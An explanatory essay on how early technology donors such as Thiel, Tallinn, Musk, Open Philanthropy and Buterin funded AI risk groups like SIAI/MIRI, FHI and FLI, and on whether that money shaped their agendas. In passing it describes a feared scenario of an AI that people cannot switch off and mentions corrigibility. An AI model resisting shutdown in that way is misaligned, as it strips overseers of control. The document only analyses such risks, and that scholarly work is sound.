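# How early tech donors shaped the agendas and public image of AI risk organizations

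## The early organizations, their donors and the sums given

AI risk organizations are nonprofits and university centres whose main purpose is to reduce catastrophic or extinction-level harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The oldest dates from 2000. For about two decades, the main ones relied on gifts from a handful of people who had made fortunes in technology, among them the investor Peter Thiel, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, and Vitalik Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. People disagree about whether that dependence shaped the groups' research, public statements and political reputation. Much of the dispute depends on who gave to whom, when, and how large each gift was relative to the recipient's budget.

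These groups use the term existential risk for a threat that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, was writing about such risks by 2001, including nanotechnology and machine intelligence, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, took shape some years later. Members of one of its charities, Giving What We Can, pledge a tenth of their earnings. The movement became a major source of donors and staff for the existential risk groups, but the first of these groups had been running for years before the movement existed.

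### The organizations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on machine intelligence, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The "singularity" is the point at which machines smarter than people start to transform the world. SIAI's tax filings gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. "Friendly" meant having goals that are good for people. The first AI risk organization therefore began with a plan to build a self-improving AI, which it stated openly in its 2001 announcement of tax-exempt status, preserved on the Foresight Institute's page *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. The institute later worked on theory, published essays on rationality and ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit,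 before it narrowed its work to mathematical research. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford in 2005. Its first patron, James Martin, was also a technology entrepreneur. He gave the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for a few FHI researchers for three years. They began with the ethics of human enhancement and moved towards AI in the early 2010s. Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. FHI closed in April 2024 after years of friction with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

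The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is the closest thing to a Cambridge counterpart. Tallinn co-founded it, and in 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. FLI does less research of its own than the other groups. According to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry, it makes grants, runs public education and advocates for policy at the United Nations, in the United States and in the European Union.

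### The donors, in order of arrival

Brian and Sabine Atkins co-founded SIAI and were its first patrons. They paid for Yudkowsky's research fellowship of $24,000 a year and let him live rent-free on property they owned, until they could no longer afford to in November 2002. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) told supporters that he would need about $32,000 a year to be no worse off, and that an earlier donor had covered the next four months. He expected little from big private foundations because he thought their interests were too narrow, their funding cycles were too slow, and they were run by "committees whose members are afraid of looking foolish to each other". He thought the most likely sources were individuals, or small foundations whose one or two founders could decide quickly without answering to anyone. SIAI found a donor much like this three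 years later.

Peter Thiel, a PayPal co-founder and venture capitalist, offered SIAI a matching challenge, a fundraiser in which a large donor matches other people's gifts at a set rate. It ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006 and matched gifts up to $100,000. SIAI reached the ceiling and so raised $200,000 in all, including Thiel's match. Thiel joined its board of advisors six days before the challenge closed. In 2007 SIAI announced a $400,000 challenge. One backer pledged half of it, plus another $50,000 if other people matched half of the challenge within the first 45 days, according to the announcement in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*. Thiel, and later his foundation, kept giving until 2015.

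Matching challenges appeal to small donors because each dollar they give seems to bring in another. It does so only if the large donor would otherwise have kept the money or spent it elsewhere, which outsiders can rarely know. Because the large donor's money comes with many smaller gifts, matching also makes a group look less dependent on one person than it may be.

Jaan Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing service Kazaa, and is a former investor in and director of the AI company DeepMind, according to his biography at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He first appears in SIAI's fundraising in December 2010, when he and Edwin Evans, later the chair of its board, offered to match gifts up to $125,000. Unlike Thiel, he spread his money across the field. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) names FHI and MIRI among his beneficiaries,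 alongside the two institutes he had co-founded. Since 2019 he has given through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant process in which a few other donors also take part.

Jed McCaleb, who created the Ripple payment network and founded the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox, gave MIRI about $500,000 in XRP, Ripple's currency, in January 2014. Cryptocurrency donations later became common, and MIRI's income came to move with cryptocurrency prices. Its year-end fundraiser raised $2.5 million in 2017 and $601,120 in 2019, a fall MIRI attributed partly to lower cryptocurrency prices.

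Musk, already an adviser to CSER, pledged $10 million to FLI in January 2015 for a worldwide programme of research grants. Galef (2015) announced the pledge in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*. It was about six times what MIRI lists as the Thiel Foundation's lifetime support, and FLI was less than a year old. FLI ran a competition and passed the funds on to researchers, including a £1 million grant for FHI and CSER that the University of Oxford reported that July in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

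Open Philanthropy supplied part of that grant, adding $1,186,000 to FLI's competition. Now called Coefficient Giving, it mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and grew out of their foundation, Good Ventures, and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Its first grant to MIRI, in August 2016, was $500,000. It gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years in October 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in February 2020. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, provided $1.46 million of the 2020 grant. Thiel and Musk had given as individuals with an interest in the subject, whereas Open Philanthropy had staff who investigated grants and published their reasons. From 2019, a Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the size of its MIRI grants.

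Vitalik Buterin was the largest donor to MIRI's 2017 fundraiser, giving $763,970 in ether, Ethereum's currency. In May 2021 he gave MIRI another 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159 at the time. He is also by far FLI's largest donor, because of an unconditional gift he made that same year.

The table compares these donors. Its totals for MIRI, except the anonymous gift, come from MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated on 30 April 2026.

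| Donor | Recipient | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian and Sabine Atkins | SIAI | to 2002 | $24,000 a year for one fellowship, plus free housing |
| Thiel Foundation | SIAI/MIRI | 2006–2015 | $1,627,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | SIAI/MIRI | from 2010 | $1,631,447 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | MIRI | from 2020 | $3,372,000 |
| Jed McCaleb | MIRI | from 2014 | $773,137 |
| Elon Musk | FLI | 2015 | $10 million (pledge) |
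| Open Philanthropy | FLI | 2015 | $1,186,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | MIRI | from 2016 | $15,925,143 |
| Vitalik Buterin | MIRI | from 2017 | $5,411,216 |
| Anonymous Ethereum investor | MIRI | 2021 | $15,592,829 |

For donors of the past five years, MIRI's figures include the matching funds that a gift brought in, so a donor's total can include other people's money. Tallinn is in effect listed twice, under his own name and through SFF. The two totals add up to about $5.0 million, close to Buterin's total, although some of SFF's money may have come from other people. MIRI doesn't list Thiel himself separately, even though he made the early gifts and the foundation came in later.

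The list covers only donors who wish to appear on it, so its largest omission is deliberate. A separate MIRI page, *Transparency and Financials*, describes three anonymous Ethereum investors who have each given at least $500,000. One of them gave in 2018 and again in 2021. The 2021 gift, made in the cryptocurrency MKR, almost equals everything Open Philanthropy has given MIRI.

### Gifts with and without conditions

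Gifts of the same size can leave a group with very different amounts of freedom, depending on whether the donor restricts how the money is spent. A group may spend an unrestricted gift, which grantmakers usually label "general support", on any part of its mission. In a typical grant, made in February 2019, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $2,652,500 over two years to spend as MIRI saw fit on alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), a summer fellows programme, workshops and internships.

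Musk's pledge to FLI, by contrast, paid for a grants programme. Most of it was to go to technical AI research and the rest to related work in fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER, 2015). SIAI also had a restricted fund in 2002. Because Yudkowsky was both a director and a research fellow, it had voluntarily adopted a rule that only gifts donors had expressly released for the fellowship could pay for it. The anonymous donor of 2021 capped MIRI's spending from the gift at $2.5 million a year through 2024 but did not tie it to a project.

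### Why $100,000 mattered to SIAI

Thiel's first gift was tiny by the standards of later AI funding but large for SIAI. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's reading of the institute's tax filings posted on the forum LessWrong, says it ended 2004 with about $32,000. SIAI reported $95,105 at the start of 2006, when the Thiel challenge was already under way, though the analyst calculated a figure nearer $165,000. Thiel's $100,000 was therefore about as much as everything SIAI owned, or at least more than half of it. It would have paid for Yudkowsky's old fellowship for four years.

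Thiel's share of the institute's income can be estimated for two years. In 2007, SIAI's donations came largely from Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). Thiel gave 39% of their combined $323,000, so his share of all donations that year was somewhat lower.

The second estimate, for 2010, draws on an interview with SIAI's staff in February 2011 by Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of GiveWell. The staff gave rough figures of $500,000 to $700,000 for income over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel, or 36% to 50% of the total. The 2010 tax return shows higher revenue of $914,898, including $756,002 in contributions, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* page. By those figures, Thiel gave about 27% of revenue and 33% of contributions. A third of all donations is probably the best single estimate, though the interview's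 "last year" and the tax year do not quite coincide.

SIAI had four full-time employees in early 2011, who earned roughly $80,000, $60,000, $50,000 and $36,000 a year. Thiel's $250,000 would have covered all four salaries and equalled half of the institute's annual spending of about $500,000.

In 2009 the institute took in $631,794 but reported $118,803 in thefts, nearly as much as Thiel gave in 2007, and its remaining assets could not have covered a year's expenses. *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an earlier draft of the LessWrong analysis, concluded that SIAI would have to cut services if any major donor left. The Singularity Summit helped a little. Its tickets and sponsorships brought in $158,891 in 2010, all of the institute's revenue that did not come from donors, but the event was also expensive to run.

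MIRI's revenue was $946,356 in 2011 and $1,633,946 in 2012. A gift of $100,000, which had once doubled its resources, was about 6% of its income in 2012. In 2017, with Open Philanthropy and the Ethereum investors among its donors, MIRI received $5,846,451 in contributions, and $100,000 would have been less than 2% of that. Thiel had stopped giving by then.

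## Three views of what the donors' money did

Most of the gifts are documented, but people disagree about what they changed. Many critics of the field hold the donor-control view, that donors set the groups' agendas through the work they funded and the requests they made. The groups and some of their donors hold the ideas-first view, that the groups chose their own agendas and donors gave or stopped giving because of those choices. Social scientists who study philanthropy offer the dependence view, that a group relying on a few donors changes without instructions from anyone, because donors' choices decide which groups survive and because staff learn to guess what donors will like.

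### The donor-control view

One argument that donors controlled AI risk organizations rests on how much the donors gave. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, has spent years mapping hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI, or a halt to it. She argues that much of their money comes from a small circle of donors in the effective altruism movement, including Dustin Moskovitz. By late 2025 her tally of the groups' funding exceeded $1 billion, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, cited her work when he argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured (Fortune, 2025).

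In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a new funding map totaling $2.879 billion, which combines money donors have already given with money projected for the future. The projected money may affect how groups behave now, if their staff expect it to arrive, but it can't explain anything a group did in 2010 or 2015. The gap between the two totals also doesn't show how much giving has grown.

The gifts that mattered most to the early groups are also hard to see in so large a total. The Thiel Foundation's lifetime support for SIAI and MIRI is less than 0.06% of it, but Thiel supplied about a third of SIAI's donations in 2010. A donor's power over a group depends on that group's budget, which a field-wide total doesn't show. Weiss-Blatt's figures support the narrower claim that a few people were in a position to steer a great many groups, but establishing whether they did so requires other evidence.

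Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres look for that evidence in the funders' beliefs. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after Google pushed her out in a dispute over a paper on language models. Torres is a philosopher. Their 2024 paper concerns seven overlapping movements, which they call TESCREAL after the initials: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, these movements share the hope that technology will produce beings far more capable than today's humans, with a vast future ahead of them. Gebru and Torres trace this hope to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They use it to explain why so many people want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. DAIR's page *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces the paper with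 the question "How did AGI come to be a dominant goal in AI?"

A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the wealthy people whom Gebru and Torres's paper connects with these ideas. The list includes Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Buterin, along with people better known for building or financing AI, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Marc Andreessen. Gebru and Torres argue that people who promise a utopia through AGI and people who warn of an AGI apocalypse share one world view. That would explain how one donor could fund both, as Thiel did when he backed SIAI and then the AI company DeepMind.

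In the summary, these people's combined contributions total tens of billions of dollars. This is many times Weiss-Blatt's total, so most of it must have gone to something other than AI risk organizations, presumably to companies. The argument's focus on shared belief is a harder problem for the donor-control view. If the donors and the groups already believed the same things, the money need not have changed anyone's mind. Paying people to say what they would have said anyway gives their views a wider audience, which Gebru and Torres think is harmful, but that is different from setting an agenda.

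Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher in information studies, and four colleagues at Princeton studied how that amplification happens. Their 2024 paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, treats the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. It examines four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Each draws people into the others. In the paper's opening example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and spends free time on research papers about making them safer. In this account, donors sped up the field's growth. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave money to many organizations,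 media projects and individuals. According to Ahmed and her colleagues, the grants expanded the community and its influence on how outsiders think about AI.

Ahmed goes further when speaking for herself. On the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she argued that the AI safety field would not have "catapulted into public attention" without hundreds of millions of dollars from its philanthropies. She said the community had created its own nonprofits, think tanks and polling organizations, whose figures on how many people fear extinction from AI reach the media and policymakers. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she added that philanthropies pay to place journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and that some fellows arrive already persuaded of the AI safety view. She also estimated that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent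 lists of the most influential people in AI come from the field.

Others have noticed the same insularity. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws on the Ahmed study to warn of an intellectual monoculture in which a close-knit group relies heavily on trust and reputation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions escaped academia's faults but may also have lost some of its strengths.

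Ahmed's evidence is good on how far the donors' money reached but weaker on how much control it gave them. Her team started with the Future Fund, and a study that starts from one donor's grants is likely to make the community look as if donors built it. She also found most of her interviewees "very earnest" and said volunteers do a good deal of the work, which would be odd if people were voicing concerns about AI risk for the money.

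In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff make the most specific claim about agendas. They date a shift of power to 2015 and 2016, when Musk's gift to FLI and then Open Philanthropy's new programme brought in people who disagreed with MIRI. The newcomers thought the technical problem of making AI safe was less intractable than MIRI did, and they expected AI to improve gradually, which would leave time to learn from existing systems. Campos and Schiff argue that the $330 million in grants Open Philanthropy had made to the field by 2023 let it "express its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels".

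This case finally has a named donor, a preference and a change of direction. But Campos and Schiff give much of the credit for the new outlook to the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who each led OpenAI's safety team for a time. Open Philanthropy may have changed the field's direction or backed people who were already changing it.

If donors controlled agendas, a group's work should change soon after a new donor becomes dominant, in a direction the donor had already asked for. The new work should stop when the donor leaves. Groups with other funding should have noticeably different programmes.

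### The ideas-first view

In Jaan Tallinn's account of how he became a donor, the ideas influenced him first. He read Yudkowsky's posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias* and came across the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI that is good enough at designing AI could improve itself, then use the improvement to improve itself again. The British statistician I. J. Good had proposed this in 1965. Tallinn, a programmer, searched the argument for bugs as he would search code. When he can't find a bug in an argument, he gives it some probability of being right. He said in 2018 that this habit helped him "evaluate arguments by a bunch of weird people at the Singularity Institute".

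He described his giving in similar terms. Over roughly ten years he offered seed funding to capable people who wanted to reduce existential risk, and gave more to those who stayed and produced something. By 2018 he had funded between 10 and 20 organizations and projects. He wanted variety among them, and felt he couldn't easily give more to one, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, because his share of its funding would have become too large.

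His opinions also changed as the field's did, and in this case the grantees influenced the donor. He started with one scenario in mind, a sudden leap in a laboratory that left people with a system they could not switch off. By 2018 he gave weight to a messier one, in which AI systems become the best planners on the planet without ever understanding their own workings. His view changed because more people had joined the field and made arguments in which he found no flaw, though he missed having a single clear idea.

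Influence ran from the organization to the donor in Thiel's case too, at least once. According to Campos and Schiff, Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, and Thiel became the company's first investor. SIAI also had its plan to build a "Friendly" AI more than four years before Thiel's first matching challenge.

The groups' influence was also large for their budgets. MIRI and FHI wrote most of the early influential articles on AI risk, and researchers still use their terms, including "alignment" and "corrigibility" (an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down). MIRI's revenue in 2011 was under $1 million. That seems too little to explain the groups' influence on its own, so their ideas presumably contributed.

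The groups say much the same about themselves. FLI, for example, has a stated policy that its donors do not determine its positions. Such statements are weak evidence, since a group controlled by a donor would also have reason to make them. Tallinn's account is stronger evidence because it gives an order of events, in which Yudkowsky's posts came before the money. But Tallinn is himself a donor, and he gave this account to a friendly audience years later. It also fits SIAI better than CSER or FLI, which Tallinn co-founded, since a co-founder doesn't need to be persuaded of a group's agenda or to impose one from outside.

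The ideas-first view has a bigger gap: it explains how one idea won over one donor, but not why other ideas found no donor. Researchers had worried for years about biased hiring software and wrongful arrests from facial recognition. Ahmed told UCLA DataX that work on such everyday harms receives far less funding than work shaped by the prospect of AGI. The arguments for working on everyday harms may be worse, or a Skype engineer may be more likely to be moved by an argument that resembles a computer program. Either way, donors choose which ideas to fund, and the ideas they fund grow.

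If this view is right, a group's agenda should change when its staff change their minds, whoever is paying. Donors should start giving after the group has taken up work they like and stop when the group drops that work. A loss of income should shrink the group without changing its views. Groups with similar beliefs should do similar work even if their money comes from very different sources.

### The dependence view

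The dependence view draws on what became known as resource dependence theory, which the organizational scholars Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in 1978. They argued that every organization needs things from outside, such as money, and that whoever supplies them gains some power over it. The supplier has more power when the organization needs the resource badly, when the supplier has a lot of say over who gets it and how they use it, and when there are few other suppliers. A supplier who would suffer just as much if the relationship ended has little leverage.

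SIAI was very vulnerable by these measures in 2010. It needed Thiel's money to keep paying its staff, and Thiel could stop giving whenever he liked without losing anything. Pfeffer and Salancik also described how managers protect themselves by looking for other suppliers or by bringing the powerful outsider in, for instance with a seat on a board. Thiel's place on SIAI's board of advisors fits the theory, although charities of all kinds give such titles to generous donors.

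Two studies of civil rights funding show what this kind of power can do to a cause. J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert (1986) looked at foundation grants to black organizations in the United States from the 1950s onwards. They found that the foundations mostly reacted to a movement they had not started. The money followed the large protests of the movement's early years and went mainly to moderate groups with professional staff. By funding some groups and not others, the foundations made the moderate and professional part of the movement larger relative to the rest, without needing to change what any group believed. Jenkins and Eckert called this "channeling".

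Megan Ming Francis (2019) studied a single relationship in more detail, between the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and one of its funders, a left-wing foundation called the Garland Fund. In the 1920s the NAACP was short of money and best known for its campaign against lynching and mob violence. Francis argues that the fund used its position to move the NAACP towards education, and so towards the legal campaign that ended in the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools. She calls this process "movement capture".

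The legal historian John Fabian Witt disagrees with Francis's reading. He stresses that the NAACP's leaders had their own reasons for the legal strategy, and that one of them, James Weldon Johnson, sat on the Garland Fund's board. On his account, the NAACP steered the fund at least as much as the fund steered the NAACP. Both scholars could read the correspondence between the two organizations, yet they still disagree. People who study AI risk organizations mostly have to rely on public statements, grant pages and tax filings, but some of them are more confident than either Francis or Witt.

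The civil rights comparison has limits. That movement had churches, members and local chapters that could carry on without foundations. Campos and Schiff describe AI risk reduction as a project led by elites, with little public participation, and they think a broader base of donors would make it more resilient. AI risk organizations should therefore depend more on their donors than civil rights organizations did. But AI risk had no mass movement with its own demands for donors to channel.

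In July 2026, Jack Lewars, who advises major donors and runs a small global health fund, compared Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to a monopsony, the only buyer in a market. Such a buyer doesn't need to give its suppliers orders, because they have nobody else to sell to and so study its tastes. Lewars recalled sitting in strategy meetings where organizations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?"

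He gave several reasons why they ask. A single programme officer, often working with poor information, can more or less decide whether a grantee survives. Smaller funders tend to follow the large one's assessments, so one rejection can lead to others. The large funder also influences which causes and organizations anyone evaluates, so others overlook what it overlooks. Lewars would therefore ask whether another funder could become a grantee's main supporter if the first withdrew, rather than count the funders in a field. He thinks the answer is often no.

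This is the most direct testimony for the dependence view, but it comes from one person, Lewars. He did not name the organizations in those meetings, and they may have had nothing to do with AI, since Coefficient Giving also funds work on global health and farm animals. He also did not say that any of them changed its plans. Asking what a well-informed funder would think may even be sensible, if the funder is usually right. Lewars wants several more funders of Coefficient Giving's size, a proposal with its own drawbacks, and he acknowledged that his advisory business and his fund give him an interest in the matter.

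Other writers have seen signs of the same thing closer to AI. Campos and Schiff note that AI safety funders and AI company leaders often know each other well. They think this may make the field's core organizations less willing to fund work that the companies would find too hostile. Ahmed told Overthink that the people who want to stop AI development until proper safeguards exist are "not particularly well funded". Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, quoted in Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), argue that what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publishing appears to depend on the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists". In September 2026, the technology news site TNW wrote that the newest money comes from "the same handful of companies", whether through founders' shares, employees' shares or corporate budgets.

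People who want a halt receive little funding, which looks a lot like channeling. It could also be plain disagreement, if donors have considered a halt and think it unworkable or unwise. The two look the same from outside, and in either case fewer people argue for a halt. The dependence view concerns that effect and includes no claim that the donors are hiding anything.

If dependence on donors is what matters, groups would move towards what they think donors like, including things the donors never asked for, and may do so before any money arrives. When a main donor leaves, some groups would close and others would adapt to the next donor. Groups with secure funding would say things that groups awaiting a renewal avoid.

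### Four tests

All three views allow that donors may have made a large difference, but they differ over what would have happened without the money. Effective altruists call this a question of counterfactual impact, and Campos and Schiff illustrate it with a researcher called Alice. If ten other teams are pursuing the same research, a grant to Alice may add very little, because the others would probably have found her results anyway. They also report a real dispute over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics said the grant had helped to speed up AI development, while its defenders replied that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, or slightly earlier. By the same reasoning, a donor changed a group's agenda only if the group would otherwise have done something else.

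Nobody can rerun history without Thiel, but the record does allow four comparisons. The views predict different things for each.

| Test | Donor control | Ideas first | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agenda change when the main donor changes? | Yes, soon afterwards | No, it changes when staff change their minds, and donors follow | Yes, sometimes before the new money arrives |
| Does it move towards the donor's stated wishes? | Yes | Only where the group already agreed | Towards what staff think the donor likes, stated or not |
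| What happens when the donor leaves? | The work the donor wanted stops | The same work continues on a smaller scale | Some groups close, others adapt to the next donor |
| Do groups with other funding behave differently? | Yes, each follows its own donors | Not much, if their beliefs are similar | Yes, mainly on subjects that could cost a grant |

Campos and Schiff report that MIRI, then called SIAI, turned in 2005 from speeding up AGI to guarding against its dangers. Their chapter attributes the change to the staff's realization that a superintelligence could do great harm. Thiel's first matching challenge opened that December, after the change, so the close dates don't show that his money caused it.

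The whole field can also change at once. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI safety groups put much more effort into policy and Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its policy grants, both in reaction to the release. A change in one group counts for more in this test if the rest of the field isn't changing at the same time.

Testing whether an organization changed to suit a donor requires a record, made before the change, of what the donor wanted. Open Philanthropy published its reasons for many grants, but Thiel and Musk left less evidence of theirs. Restricted gifts are especially hard to interpret. FLI ran a grants programme with Musk's $10 million, but it had accepted the money for that purpose, so the programme shows only that FLI followed the terms of the gift. FLI was also so new that it had hardly had time to form other plans that the gift could have changed.

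Cases where donor and grantee disagreed beforehand help distinguish the three views. If the grantee then moves towards the donor's position, that is evidence of influence, although the donor may simply have had the better argument. If the grantee keeps its position and the donor keeps giving, that counts against both control and dependence. This test can't distinguish the views when the two agreed from the start, which is probably true of most gifts.

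Departures can reveal more, provided the donor left for reasons unrelated to the group. The ideas-first view predicts that donors will leave over a change in the agenda, so such an exit isn't a neutral test of what their money did. A bankruptcy is much closer to one. The Future Fund dissolved in November 2022, when Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt, and Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong" afterwards. This counts against the view that his money held the field together. But FTX was one funder among several, and Open Philanthropy was still making grants. The collapse is better evidence about individual grantees, some of which had no comparable donor to turn to.

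Pfeffer and Salancik's theory concerns resources that an organization still needs. Once an organization has received an unconditional gift, the donor has little influence over it beyond its hope of another. By this theory, Buterin's unconditional gift of 2021 should have left FLI freer than a two-year grant from Open Philanthropy would have, even though far more of FLI's money then came from one man.

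Comparing groups with different funding is the hardest test to run fairly, because groups also choose their funders. A group that wants to criticize AI companies may avoid donors who own shares in them, in which case its boldness would explain its funding rather than the reverse. FLI, for example, published the 2023 open letter, signed by Musk, that called for a pause in AI development. Holders of the dependence view can attribute the letter to FLI's unconditional money, while holders of the ideas-first view can answer that FLI's founders were worried enough to publish it anyway. Positions that the same group took before and after its funding changed are a better guide, where they exist.

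The dependence view can explain almost anything, since a group that changes can be said to be pleasing its donors and a group that doesn't can be said to have been pleasing them already. To be worth testing, the view has to rule something out. The clearest candidate is a group that relied on one donor for most of its income, had no other money in prospect, and publicly took a position the donor was known to dislike. A few such cases would seriously weaken the view. The ideal comparison for the other side would be groups with serious ideas about AI risk that never found a donor, but these are by far the hardest to find.

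## Whether donors changed MIRI's research

MIRI has the longest record of any AI risk organization, and both its donors and its work changed several times. After early years of conferences and essays, it turned to mathematics in 2013, added machine learning in 2016 and dropped most of the machine learning work a year later. From 2018 it kept most of its new research private. If donors set the agenda, some of these changes should coincide with changes in its major donors.

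### From building an AI to studying one

American charities state their purpose in their annual tax returns. Timelines lists the wording that SIAI, and later MIRI, used. The table shortens that wording and adds the main donors of the time.

| Years | Stated purpose | Main donors |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI | Brian and Sabine Atkins until 2002, Thiel from December 2005 |
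| 2007–2009 | Develop safe, self-modifying AGI and foster a research community around it | Thiel, Robert Zahra and Brian Cartmell (in 2007) |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory and details of safe self-improving AI, foster a research community, and improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology | Thiel, with about a third of donations in 2010; Tallinn from December 2010 |
| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and build one "as necessary" | Thiel Foundation, Tallinn, Jed McCaleb from 2014 |

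By 2013 the institute listed building an AI, once its whole purpose, last of four activities, after research, raising awareness and advising people. Thiel was a donor through all three revisions of its stated purpose, and he has since complained that the institute stopped pushing AI forward. So its stated purpose moved away from the preferences of one of its main donors. The 2007 version, the first after Thiel began donating, committed the institute to developing AGI, but the founders had made much the same commitment before then.

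Yudkowsky had changed his mind before any of these revisions. Hagey's *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (2025) describes him as an early advocate of speeding up the singularity. According to Timelines, he realized between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily share human morality. Both his change of mind and the institute's turn towards caution in 2005 came before Thiel's first matching challenge.

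SIAI came closest to building an AI after Thiel became a donor. In 2007 it appointed Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wanted to create AGI, as director of research. A year later, an SIAI grant helped start OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. Goertzel's company, Novamente, contributed software and designs it had developed since 2001, and Google's Summer of Code funded 11 student interns for the project.

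OpenCog is weak evidence that donors controlled SIAI's research, because SIAI lost interest in the project while Thiel was still giving. Thiel, an investor who liked fast technological progress, did become one of SIAI's three main donors, and SIAI began paying for AGI software. But after Tyler Emerson, the executive director who had brought Thiel in, left in early 2009, SIAI gave OpenCog less attention, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. Thiel's gifts roughly doubled between 2007 and 2010. He may not have cared about OpenCog either way, but if he did, SIAI dropped it anyway and he still gave more.

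### What Friendly AI research involved

Friendly AI researchers studied how to design an AI that would still want what people want after rewriting itself many times. SIAI assumed that an advanced AI would try to maximize a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes. A powerful AI would bring about whatever outcome scored highest, so a slightly wrong formula could be disastrous.

MIRI (2013) divided the work into mathematics problems, which researchers could state precisely, and philosophy problems, which they could not yet state that way. One philosophy problem was how to work out what humanity's values would become on reflection. The standard example of a mathematics problem was the "Löbian obstacle", named after the logician Martin Löb.

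Suppose an AI has designed a better version of itself and must prove that the new version is safe before switching it on. The obvious proof would first show that the new version acts only on statements it can prove, and then that whatever it can prove is true. Löb's theorem blocks the second step. For any statement P, a formal system of the usual kind can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. An AI therefore can't give a general guarantee for a successor that reasons by the same rules. It could give one for a successor with weaker rules, but then each generation could prove less than the last.

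Problems like this became the core of what MIRI later called its Agent Foundations agenda, which was about how an ideal reasoner should work, whatever software it ran on. MIRI was drawn to this generality, but critics saw it as the agenda's weakness because the work had little contact with the AI systems people were building.

### Karnofsky's critique and the turn to mathematics

In May 2012 Karnofsky posted a long critique of SIAI on LessWrong. GiveWell's readers had repeatedly asked it to evaluate SIAI, and he explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend a donation. He made three objections to SIAI's ideas.

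The first was that even a "Friendly" AI would be extremely dangerous. He imagined that SIAI had written a formal argument that its AI's goals were safe, and that 100 of the world's most qualified people had checked it. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if SIAI then switched the AI on, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment.

Karnofsky's second objection was that SIAI had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. Karnofsky thought that almost all software worked this way and that an advanced AI could too. He thought SIAI was assuming, with hardly any argument, that an AGI would act by itself.

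Finally, he thought SIAI's scenario depended on too many specific assumptions. He estimated an over 90% chance that its distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

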